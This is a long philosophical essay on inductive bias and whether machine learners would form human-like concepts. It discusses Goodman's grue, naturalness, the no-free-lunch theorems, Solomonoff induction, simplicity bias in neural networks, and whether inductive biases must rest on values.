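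David Lewis used natural properties to explain what someone's thoughts are about, which is close to the question of whether two learners share a concept. He discusses Saul Kripke's example of quaddition, an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some bound. A pupil who has done only small sums has behaved exactly as someone who meant quaddition would. Lewis says that the pupil means addition because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and the more natural content is the correct interpretation by default. Someone could still intend to quadd, but would have to say or think something that counts against the ordinary interpretation. Similarly, if a person's behaviour fits both the belief that emeralds are green and the belief that they are grue (green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue), the person believes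 that they are green.

A machine would presumably get the same benefit of the doubt. If nothing it does distinguishes green from grue, Lewis's principle gives it the concept green. If it meets a green emerald in 2040 and files it with the sapphires, the presumption lapses. So the principle settles how to interpret an ambiguous learner, but it does not describe any mechanism that would stop a learner from projecting grue. (The hypothesis that many learners form the same natural abstractions does need such a mechanism.)

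Pruss (2021) argues against the idea that naturalness explains good induction. Whether a thing is green depends on a complicated mix of the light it emits and the light it reflects under normal conditions. "Emissively black", which roughly means giving off no visible light of its own, is much easier to define in terms of basic physics. Emeralds are emissively black. Call something "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is emissively black, or exists wholly after 2100 and is emissively white. Eblite is defined in the same way as grue, but Pruss argues that it is more natural than green. If more natural categories were better for induction, we should be more willing to project "eblite" than "green", and so expect emeralds that exist wholly after 2100 to give off white light.

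Defenders of Lewis's view can partly answer this objection by comparing only direct rivals. The relevant rival to "emeralds are eblite" is "emeralds are emissively black", which uses a more natural predicate, so the comparison gives the right result. But this means giving up a fixed level of naturalness above which a predicate is safe to project.

A harder problem is how a learner could tell which properties are natural. The learner sees only stones, and the stones fit both hypotheses. Scorzato points out that it is very difficult to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts without mentioning that quarks appear in our best theories. But then we are using the theories to decide what is natural, instead of using naturalness to choose the theories. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* goes further and proposes ways to rebuild Lewis's other accounts without perfectly natural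 properties.

This answer gives the strongest reason to expect very different learners to agree, since the natural properties would be the same for a person, a network and a Martian. But the categories they agreed on might not be the ones we need. Green is far from perfectly natural, so a machine that tracked natural properties better than we do might predict the full reflectance spectrum of the next emerald and still have no category that matched our "green".

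### The price of a bad vocabulary

The dependence of simplicity on language looks less serious once someone asks how large it is. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication and offers only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer stuck with this language would define multiplication once and then forget about F. One definition that works is:

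xy = [F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y] / 2

For 3 times 4, F(3, 4) is 62 and F(3, 0) is 42, so the formula gives (20 + 4)/2 = 12. The definition takes one line of code, and every later program can use it.

Speakers of the grue language can likewise define "green" once, in perhaps twenty symbols. If a hypothesis takes a million symbols to state, twenty more make almost no difference. Aaronson argues that when two languages differ only in such details, translation lengthens a hypothesis by at most a polynomial factor, and often by no more than a constant. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", one that matters less as learning problems grow. The exception is a language that lacks expressive power. In a language without differential equations, Newton's mechanics would need a huge table of precomputed solutions and would look no more elegant than the epicycles it replaced.

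Aaronson says that this doesn't solve the riddle. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both very short, so a difference of twenty symbols could easily reverse which one is shorter. Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs higher priors, has the same weakness when the programs are short. It seems to Aaronson that no analysis of language can explain why green fits the structure of the world and grue doesn't, because that is a question about the world.

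The result implies that two learners with equally expressive languages would broadly agree on which complicated theories are absurdly long, whatever their basic vocabulary. They could still disagree about a simple predicate applied to a handful of stones, and many everyday categories are more like that predicate than like a complicated theory.

### Shapes and measurements

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed a geometrical test. He represented each thing as a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or time. A region of this space is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. He suggested that natural properties are the convex regions, and that these are the ones to project.

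Objects can be plotted by wavelength and date of first examination. If green runs from 520 to 560 nanometres and blue from 450 to 490, green is a straight band across all dates, which is convex. Grue is a green band that stops at time t and a blue band that starts there. A 530-nanometre stone first examined ten years before t is grue, and so is a 470-nanometre stone first examined ten years after t. The point halfway between them, at t and 500 nanometres, is neither green nor blue, so it is not grue, and grue fails the convexity test.

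But on a map drawn with a grue–bleen dimension instead of wavelength, grue would be the straight band and green the broken one, so the test is only as good as the choice of dimensions. Scorzato adds that the rule is too strong, because science depends on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these the choice of geometry is largely arbitrary. The rule is also too weak, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions can use only convex properties and still be a terrible theory.

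A differently built learner would share our convex regions if it shared our dimensions and measured distance along them as we do. But networks often construct their own dimensions during training, so a category that forms one convex region in a network's space could be split into separate pieces in ours.

Scorzato's proposal applies convexity only to measurement. He assumes that a single direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, for example, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C". Suppose a jeweller examines a new green emerald within a minute of t, using a clock accurate only to a minute. The result is a single convex range in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before t and bleen if it was just after. On Scorzato's assumption,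 the jeweller has therefore measured colour and time directly and calculated grue from them.

Scorzato answers the obvious objection that somebody could build a grue detector by arguing that it would either lose accuracy or require new physics. The detector could report one large range that covers both green before t and blue after t, but it would then be less accurate than a colorimeter and a clock. To match their accuracy without splitting that range, it would need new laws of electrodynamics and at least one new measurable quantity. The old quantities would still be needed, because even if emeralds are grue, some other objects stay green after t.

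Grue would also be awkward to use long after t. If a drawer held green emeralds in 2050 and there was no record of when anyone first saw them, no instrument could establish which of them were grue.

These limits let Scorzato measure simplicity in a way that avoids the Ξ trick. He defines a theory's epistemic complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and agree on which quantities are measurable and how precisely. The assumptions must list the directly measurable quantities. Ξ = 0 is short, but in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex error, so it isn't an equivalent formulation. If two theories are equally accurate, scientists discard the one that is clearly more complex.

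He tests this on a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everybody except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, and claim that Ξ-people rarely lie. That claim is as short as the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie. But to gain anything from it, the believer would have to use "Ξ-people" throughout history and science. Every survey on any subject would then have to ask about Bielefeld, and no such records exist.

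Scorzato calls this a solution to the riddle and says nobody has published a counterexample. The most serious objection is that it seems circular, because people learned by induction what clocks and colorimeters can measure, and in doing so they projected ordinary predicates. He accepts that his rule has no deeper justification. In his view, asking for proof that simple theories will keep succeeding raises Hume's riddle again, whereas Goodman's riddle is only about which rule scientists in fact follow. On that reading, his proposal is the most precise of the answers here, but it does not guarantee what colour the next emerald will be.

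It also has the clearest consequence for machines. A learner with a wavelength sensor and a clock would have the same reason we do to prefer green to grue, regardless of its architecture or the language it had learned. That would rule out the most bizarre categories but would not help us choose among ordinary ones. For example, an observer can record both whether a cup has a handle and whether people drink from it without checking the date, and "cups have handles" is not a longer description than "people drink from cups".

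## Can a learner generalise without an inductive bias?

A learner could not choose between "cups have handles" and "people drink from cups" by using ten thousand photographs or by comparing the lengths of the two descriptions. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning, which is learning from examples labelled with the right answers. The theorems show that every learner that works only from such examples faces a general form of this problem.

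In the simplest version, there are finitely many possible items, and each has one of two labels. A learning algorithm is any rule that takes some labelled items and guesses the label of every other item. Only its guesses on these unseen items are scored, because it could get the training items right by memorising them. The theorem is that every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen items wrong on average, when all possible ways of labelling the items count equally. This is no better than tossing a coin.

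### Three days of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) begins with an example in which someone gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning for three days and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only what the earlier bowls were like. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule needs an answer for seven situations: the first morning, the two possible pasts on the second morning, and the four possible pasts on the third. So there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

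Here is how many wrong predictions three of these rules make in each history. The second and third rules both predict T on the first morning.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 rules. For any rule, exactly one history produces a given pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right, because the rule's prediction each morning and whether it was right together determine the state of the bowl. There are eight patterns and eight histories, so each rule produces each pattern exactly once. "Same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" therefore do equally well over the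 eight histories, although the first looks like learning from experience and the second looks perverse.

### Four ways to finish a category

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second example has eight possible bowls, described by three yes-or-no features, and a learner who has tasted six of them. The three features of the cup example work just as well. Suppose that a person labels six of the eight combinations:

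| Object | Handle | Ceramic | Made for drinking from | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | yes | yes | yes | cup |
| tin mug | yes | no | yes | cup |
| milk jug | yes | yes | no | not a cup |
| suitcase | yes | no | no | not a cup |
| plate | no | yes | no | not a cup |
| book | no | no | no | not a cup |
| tea bowl | no | yes | yes | ? |
| paper cone | no | no | yes | ? |

These examples are more informative than the original photographs, because the jug and the suitcase rule out "cups are things with handles". Of the 256 ways to label eight combinations, four still fit:

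- Both remaining objects are cups. A cup is anything made for drinking from.
- Neither is a cup. A cup must also have a handle.
- Only the tea bowl is a cup. A cup must also have a handle or be ceramic.
- Only the paper cone is a cup. A cup must also have a handle or not be ceramic.

The person meant the first of the four labellings. Whichever one a learner picks, it will get both objects right if that labelling is the true one, one object right if either of two others is true, and neither right if the remaining one is true.

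The same count works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers n possible items and k possible labels. After a learner has seen m items, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit what it has seen, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular label to any particular unseen item. With eight items, two labels and six examples, these numbers are 4 and 2. The proof doesn't depend on which labels the learner saw. The proof of the ugly duckling theorem, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a precursor, is similarly independent of any facts about the objects being compared.

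### What the average assumes

Counting all labellings equally gives each of the 256 a probability of 1/256. Labels for other objects then can never change the probability that the paper cone is a cup, even though equal weighting may look neutral. Before the person labels anything, half of the 256 labellings make the cone a cup, so the probability is 1/2. After six labels, two of the remaining four do, so the probability is still 1/2. If the person adds that the tea bowl is a cup, two labellings remain and one of them makes the cone a cup, which again gives 1/2.

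Taking a uniform average therefore assumes that examples carry no information about anything else. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that learning would be impossible in a universe where this was true, and they see little significance in all algorithms being equally good there.

Wolpert answers that anyone who thinks the real distribution of problems isn't uniform still has to show that it favours their own algorithm, since it could just as well favour a rival. He writes in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" on which one algorithm beats another as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption of uniformity from labellings to distributions over labellings, where it needs just as much justification. They also doubt that it is meaningful to say the universe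 assigns objective probabilities to learning problems.

The dispute is partly about emphasis, because Wolpert also says, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that nobody should read the theorems as recommending a uniform distribution. It is a tool for proving things about other distributions. The more useful result for comparing learners is a formula for how well an algorithm does on a given distribution. In a simple case like the cups, it comes to this:

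expected accuracy = sum over possible labellings of (probability of the labelling) × (accuracy under that labelling)

Suppose that, given the six labels, the four remaining labellings have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order listed above. A learner that classifies by drinking alone has accuracies of 1, 0, ½ and ½ on them, so its expected accuracy is 0.7 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.8. A learner that also requires a handle has accuracies of 0, 1, ½ and ½, so its expected accuracy is 0.2. If the four labellings were equally probable, both learners would score 0.5. A learner's expected accuracy therefore depends on how well its accuracies, which describe only the learner, are "aligned", in Wolpert's word, with the probabilities, which describe only the world.

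The argument that a learner needs a bias does not depend on averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker theorem, that any algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the cup table, for example, if neither remaining object is a cup, the drinking rule fails and the rule that requires a handle succeeds.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for learners that try to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Some show that every learner has what he calls an evil twin, a second learner that succeeds only where the first fails. The easiest way to build one is to reverse every prediction. Other results show that for every learner, another succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no learner is best. In the simplest setting, each learner eventually predicts correctly on only countably many sequences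 and fails on uncountably many.

### Supplying the bias separately

These theorems apply to algorithms that draw conclusions from data alone, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call data-only. They point out that many standard algorithms are instead model-dependent, because they also need a model as an input, meaning a set of hypotheses or a prior. Bayesian learning is the clearest example, since Bayes' rule has nothing to update without a prior.

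The distinction explains how some algorithms can be better than others despite the theorems. Cross-validation, for example, means holding back part of the data, testing several candidate algorithms on it and choosing the one that does best. Wolpert compares it with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the worst. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse, but no scientist would use it. He concludes that scientists share a prior that they never debate and would find very hard to write down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this comparison is misleading because a user of cross-validation also supplies the candidates. We can reasonably ask only that the method do as well as possible given those candidates, and learning theory can show that cross-validation does this better than anti-cross-validation.

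*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a typical guarantee. If a set of rules has limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, and there are enough examples, the rule with the fewest errors on the examples will probably do nearly as well on new items as the best rule in the set. This assumes that the examples and new items are drawn independently from the same source. In the original cup case, that source supplied only mugs with handles, so the guarantee would cover the next mug but not the paper cone.

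A guarantee of this kind also doesn't determine which set of rules the learner should be given. Two networks could run the same algorithm and form different categories because their engineers gave them different sets of rules. If a set contained only rules about handles and materials, even the best rule in it might be a bad one.

### Can a learner learn its bias?

People might expect "cup" to depend on use because so many other words for artefacts do, such as "hammer", "chair" and "umbrella". A child who has learned a hundred such words has some experience of what categories are like. Perhaps a machine could also acquire a human-like bias from earlier learning problems.

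Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same theorem applies when a learner gets its bias from past experience. Each finished learning problem becomes one item in a larger problem, and the complete category it revealed becomes that item's label. With eight objects there are 256 possible categories, so the larger problem has 256 possible labels. After a learner has seen a hundred categories in full, the possible sequences that fit this experience split equally among all 256 candidates for the next category. Logic alone gives no reason to expect the next category to depend on use, even if the first hundred did. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that past experience cannot be the "root justification" for a bias.

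Their toy model of evolution illustrates the same point. Each day, creatures receive a number from 0 to 18 and respond with a number in the same range, surviving only if they return the number they received. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those correctly. On the fourth day the number is 0. If the original population contained every possible creature in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer, the same fraction as if the first three days had never happened.

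Many of the survivors follow some other regular pattern. One computes x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and takes the remainder after dividing by 19. It matches the identity function on 4, 8 and 11 but gives 9 for an input of 0. Allowing only a small family of rules, such as straight lines, would exclude it, but the size of the family doesn't explain why we prefer the lines. There are 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, and the excluded rule also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics with the same x³ and x² terms.

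Real evolution did not start from a uniform population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones, so creatures that return their input would have been common from the beginning. Quine's appeal to natural selection therefore needs a bias in the starting population as well as a history of successful predictions.

This result is about what ultimately justifies a bias. It doesn't rule out a learner acquiring a useful bias from experience if it starts with some initial bias. It also leaves open whether two learners' concepts will match, since both could have acquired the same bias without either having a justification that answers Hume's problem of induction.

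### Relying on short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues think the only known answer to the problem of the first bias starts from Solomonoff induction. This method, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight, and Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. Nobody can run it, because no general procedure can determine which programs will keep producing output.

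Its attraction is a guarantee that holds for any data at all. Let M(x) be the probability that the whole mixture gave to the data x, and let ν(x) be the probability that one particular program gave to it. If that program started with weight w, then M(x) is at least w·ν(x), and so:

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w)

A standard measure of a predictor's loss, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the observations. If a program has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the mixture, the mixture's total loss can exceed the program's by at most 20 bits, however many observations there are.

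But the choice of language matters here, as it did with grue. The 20 could be 20,000 in another programming language, and for a finite sequence that difference may be all that matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the method assign to a sequence "can be literally anything", if one is free to choose the languages afterwards. For any two versions there are even infinite sequences on which their predictions never come together. (If a computable process generates the data, both versions almost certainly converge on the correct probabilities, but a child learning "cup" does not have infinitely many cups.)

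Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring a program's length relative to everything the learner already has access to, which they call the learner's information vantage point. A method that is long in absolute terms can be very short for a learner that already has its parts. They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, which takes many thousands of characters to write out, fewer as a compressed file, and one line as a download command. For a reader who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

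They then prove that another predictor's advantage over this version of Solomonoff induction is at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks, up to a constant. A program that already contained next year's stock prices would predict them much better, but nobody is in a position to write it. Any language that the learner can reach is already part of its vantage point, so a short pointer is enough to specify it.

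This is a good reply to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it works by tying the bias to a particular learner. A person's vantage point includes an evolved visual system, an upbringing and a language. A network trained on human text would share more of this vantage point than one trained on video from the drifting buoy. On this account, the two networks should begin with different biases. Ebtekar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not predict accurately, but they claim that no realistic alternative would do substantially better.

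Some researchers say there is some evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this is informative, because for any method a computer can run, someone could choose a programming language and a limit on computing time that would make it count as an approximation. The description would therefore fit both a network that accepts paper cones as cups and one that rejects them.

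An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable prediction method can be universal. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, although a short program that runs the same construction would predict every digit correctly. Sterkenburg advises working out which bias a given learner has and where that bias is suitable.

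### Simplicity in networks and in data

Neural networks do seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this bias matches the real world, so the no-free-lunch theorems matter little in practice. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. At most one in 512 sequences of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the sequence itself. A uniform average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

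Goldblum and colleagues use compression to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that beats chance on a large dataset can compress its labels, because the classifier and a list of corrections are enough to recover them. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so for almost all random labelings of a large dataset, no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than chance. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image collections, the result was in most cases far smaller than a direct list of the labels.

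The researchers also tested neural networks for a preference for simplicity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained language models with randomly set parameters also favoured simple continuations. In another experiment, the researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. These networks still generalised well, although the tables had no spatial structure.

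The untrained models had learned nothing from people, so if people also prefer simple patterns, networks share one human bias from the start. That bias would favour "made for drinking from" as the rule for the eight objects in the table, because it uses one feature and the three rival rules use two or three. But suppose a network had learned "mug-shaped" as a single feature instead of "made for drinking from". The shortest rule that fits the six labels would then be "cups are mug-shaped", which excludes both the tea bowl and the cone. The network would disagree with a person even though both had the same preference for simple rules.

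Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what the simplicity is measured relative to, and why. Their theorem about learning to learn is also an objection to arguments from past success.

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity. The classical guarantees require the whole set of rules available to the learner to be simple, so a small set of very complicated rules would get the same guarantee as a small set of simple ones. Modern networks have an enormous set of rules available, and in a 2017 experiment they fitted even random labels almost perfectly. The new explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the single rule that the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data. They think that calling the network's preference for certain rules "simplicity" makes a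 substantial assumption about the world sound like good method.

They consider several explanations for why datasets contain simple patterns. One is that the patterns come partly from how people collect and classify things. To the extent that this is true, a network's success with simple rules would depend on human choices about data, which are a less obvious kind of shared bias. They find this explanation less plausible for internet text, which people hardly construct as data.

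### Finding the factors behind unlabelled data

All of the examples so far had labels. One aim of learning without labels is to find the separate factors that make images differ, such as an object's size and brightness. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one of these factors changes only one part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, no method can learn such a representation from unlabelled data without biases about both the model and the data.

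The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Let s be an object's size and b its brightness, measured so that each follows a standard bell curve, and suppose that they are independent. Now define two mixtures:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v also follow standard bell curves and are also independent. Since size s and brightness b can be calculated from u and v, any process that makes images from s and b could be rewritten to make the same images, equally often, from u and v. A learner that sees only images therefore can't tell whether the basic factors are size and brightness or the two mixtures, and a representation that separates one pair will mix the other. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors and to other distributions.

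The mixtures resemble grue and bleen. If two learners measured the straight-line distances between objects, one using s and b and the other using u and v, they would get the same results. Any test of representational alignment based on those distances would therefore show a perfect match. But if each learner formed a category by cutting its first factor at zero, one would group the larger-than-average objects together and the other would group objects by a mixture of size and brightness.

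Locatello and colleagues stress that the task may still be possible in practice if real data have some structure that a suitable bias can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of images whose factors they knew. The random starting point and a method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so two networks with the same architecture, data and training method could separate the factors to quite different degrees. They could not pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

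### From some bias to the same bias

The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of a logical mistake. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain it, every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption they all require, just as everybody having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everybody's mother. It would be easy to make the same mistake here by moving from "every learner needs a bias" to "every learner with our categories needs our bias."

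Suppose the oatmeal is tasty on all three days. A rule is perfect if it predicts T on the first morning, after T and after TT. Its predictions for the other four possible pasts make no difference, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 128 rules are perfect. These include "always T" and "same as yesterday". The two rules have different biases, but their predictions differ only after a bad bowl, and this history has none. If the third bowl is bad instead, both rules wrongly predict T for it.

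Two learners can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. If a network classifies only objects with handles as cups, two copies of it will agree about every paper cone, and both will be wrong by human standards. High accuracy does limit disagreement, however. When there are only two labels, two learners disagree about an item only if exactly one of them is wrong, so if each is wrong about at most 5% of items, they disagree about at most 10%, whatever their biases.

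This limit applies only if both learners are trying to predict the same thing. A person and a machine can both predict whether an object leaks, which is a matter of fact. But whether the object is a cup depends on how people use the word, and a machine that only had to predict leaks could do so perfectly without grouping paper cones with mugs.

Someone who expects an AI's categories to be alien can also cite this count. Only 16 of the 128 rules are perfect in the history TTT, and the proportion of perfect rules shrinks quickly as days are added. For any given 30-day history, fewer than one rule in a billion would make no mistakes, so a bias chosen at random would almost certainly fail to match one that works.

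Developers test networks on held-out data and discard the designs that do badly, so the networks people use are far from a random sample of possible learners. The no-free-lunch theorems treat all possible labellings alike, so they cannot show how similar these networks will be to one another or to humans.

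## Are the required biases value judgements?

A learner that classifies cups more by their use for drinking than by their handles treats the first property as more important. People also call things "important" when they care about them, and several philosophers have argued that no learner can generalise without relying on values. If those values had to include moral and political ones, a machine would need some of our ethics before it could share our concept of a cup.

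### Four things called "value-laden"

A learner could come to prefer the rule "cups are things made for drinking from" in at least four ways:

- It has a bare weighting. A network's random starting numbers happened to make it respond more to signs of drinking than to handles. Nobody wanted this, and the network has no reason for it.
- It prefers an epistemic virtue, a feature such as simplicity that supposedly makes a theory more likely to be true. The drinking rule is simpler than its rivals.
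- It has a practical interest. A thirsty person wants something that holds water and doesn't care about handles.
- It has a moral or political value. A town council bans disposable cups to reduce litter, and it counts paper cones as cups because they end up in the same gutters.

The weights could be identical in all four cases. The ugly duckling theorem shows that a learner needs a weighting, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that it needs an inductive bias. Neither proof involves truth, thirst or litter, and a weighting alone meets both requirements.

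Watanabe concluded from his theorem that, since logic treats all predicates equally, their unequal importance comes from outside logic and expresses a valuation. He is right that it comes from outside logic, but it need not express a valuation, since non-logical sources also include the pigments in a human eye and the random initial weights of a neural network. And if a predicate's importance measured how natural the property is, as Lewis thought, it would be a fact about the world rather than about anybody's concerns.

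People also use "value-laden" both for the causes of a choice and for the reasons behind it. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* separates the two using a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward. Every machine learning project exists because somebody wanted something, and its errors affect people, so in the causal sense all of machine learning is trivially value-laden. The interesting claims are about reasons, which can motivate a choice or justify it. In Ward's example, a politician votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home, but justifies the vote by citing inequalities in healthcare. Sterkenburg applies the distinction to engineers' choices, since it isn't clear what it would mean for an algorithm to choose its own design.

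### From no free lunch to values

*Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* (Dotan, 2018) makes the most direct attempt to get from the theorems to values. It concerns theory choice, which means deciding which hypothesis to accept. A non-epistemic value, in this debate, is any consideration that bears on something other than whether a hypothesis is true. Many philosophers had already argued that such values influence science, usually with examples from medicine or environmental research. Dotan worried that critics could easily reply that scientists are imperfect, or that only politically charged sciences are affected. Neither reply would apply to a mathematical theorem about all learning algorithms.

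The fuller version, which Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, developed, has three steps:

1. If we assume nothing about the problem, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy on new cases. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to favour one of them.
2. Other epistemic virtues need a justification too. We can't say that simple hypotheses tend to be more accurate, because step 1 has ruled that out.
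3. Something still has to decide, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

In the example of the tea bowl and the paper cone, if the four labellings that still fit are equally probable, choosing the simplest rule does no better than choosing the most complicated one. A person who picks the drinking rule must then have some other reason, perhaps that rejecting a usable cup would be a nuisance.

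Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, dispute step 1, denying that the theorems imply equal expected error for all hypotheses. Sterkenburg agrees with them and says the mistake comes from the uniform average. When the four labellings had unequal probabilities, the drinking rule did far better than the rule that also requires a handle.

Dotan defends the uniform average by saying that it represents making no assumptions. A puzzle about a cube factory, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made famous, shows why it can't. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less?

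| How we sort the cubes | Equal ranges | Probability of the lowest range |
|---|---|---|
| by side, up to 2 cm | 2 | 1/2 |
| by area of a face, up to 4 cm² | 4 | 1/4 |
| by volume, up to 8 cm³ | 8 | 1/8 |

A cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its face is at most 1 cm² and its volume at most 1 cm³, so the lowest range contains the same cubes each time. Treating the labels as equally probable gives this one proposition three different probabilities. Dotan could avoid this by saying that side length is the right way to describe the cubes, but that would be an assumption about the problem, and step 1 was supposed to make none. So the theorem with the uniform average either leads to incoherent probabilities or doesn't apply to theory choice.

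I find this convincing against the claim that all hypotheses are equally accurate. But it doesn't show that data alone can determine which hypothesis to choose, because some versions of the theorem don't rely on an average. Sterkenburg grants that Dotan needs only the weaker conclusion that a learner must add some assumption to the data. Dotan's argument then depends on whether that assumption has to be non-epistemic.

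Sterkenburg's example is a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. The chemist believes, following a principle of the mineralogist René Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, and so expects every other sample of the salt to have the same shape. The principle goes well beyond the data from one sample, but it is still a belief about crystals, and the chemist relies on it because it seems true. In our terms, it is an inductive bias with an epistemic motivation.

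Dotan can ask what justifies the belief about crystals. Presumably earlier samples do, but drawing a conclusion from those also required an assumption. If we keep asking, we arrive at Hume's problem. (Dotan argues that the no-free-lunch challenge is distinct from Hume's, whereas Sterkenburg thinks it only states Hume's more precisely.) Non-epistemic values can't supply the missing justification either, because they would have to solve the problem of induction, and wanting a fairer society, for example, is not evidence about the shape of the next crystal.

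Step 3 also leaves out the possibility of choosing among the four labellings by a coin toss or through a network's random starting weights. Neither would be a good method, but a learner that used one would have all the bias the theorem requires without having any values.

### Could a perfect engineer keep values out?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson reaches a conclusion similar to Dotan's without relying on the theorem. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could build a learning algorithm free of values. She begins with underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits many hypotheses. Learners narrow these down using assumptions that she calls canons of inference. Defenders of value-free science accept this and say that the canons should be purely epistemic, such as Thomas Kuhn's accuracy, fruitfulness, consistency,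 breadth of scope and simplicity.

Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson gives two arguments that epistemic canons cannot be separated from non-epistemic ones. One is about how people justify the canons. Kuhn's list favours theories that agree with other accepted theories, while Longino's alternative list favours theories that depart from them. If the accepted theories have ignored women, requiring agreement with them helps keep women invisible, and requiring novelty helps end this. Johnson concludes that social and political values guide the choice of canon either way.

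The other argument is that a canon can take on the political values of the setting where it is used. The American drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although on average their bodies process it differently. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson says that earlier researchers had treated male metabolism as the standard case for the sake of simplicity, and that simplicity in that setting carried male privilege.

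The case shows convincingly that an innocent-looking assumption can have a political history and do serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity itself is political. Simplicity favours a single dose for everybody, but it does not determine whether that dose should suit men or women, so something else made men the standard. The assumption that one dose suits everybody was also a false claim about human bodies, and measurements of women's blood could have corrected it without any change in the researchers' politics.

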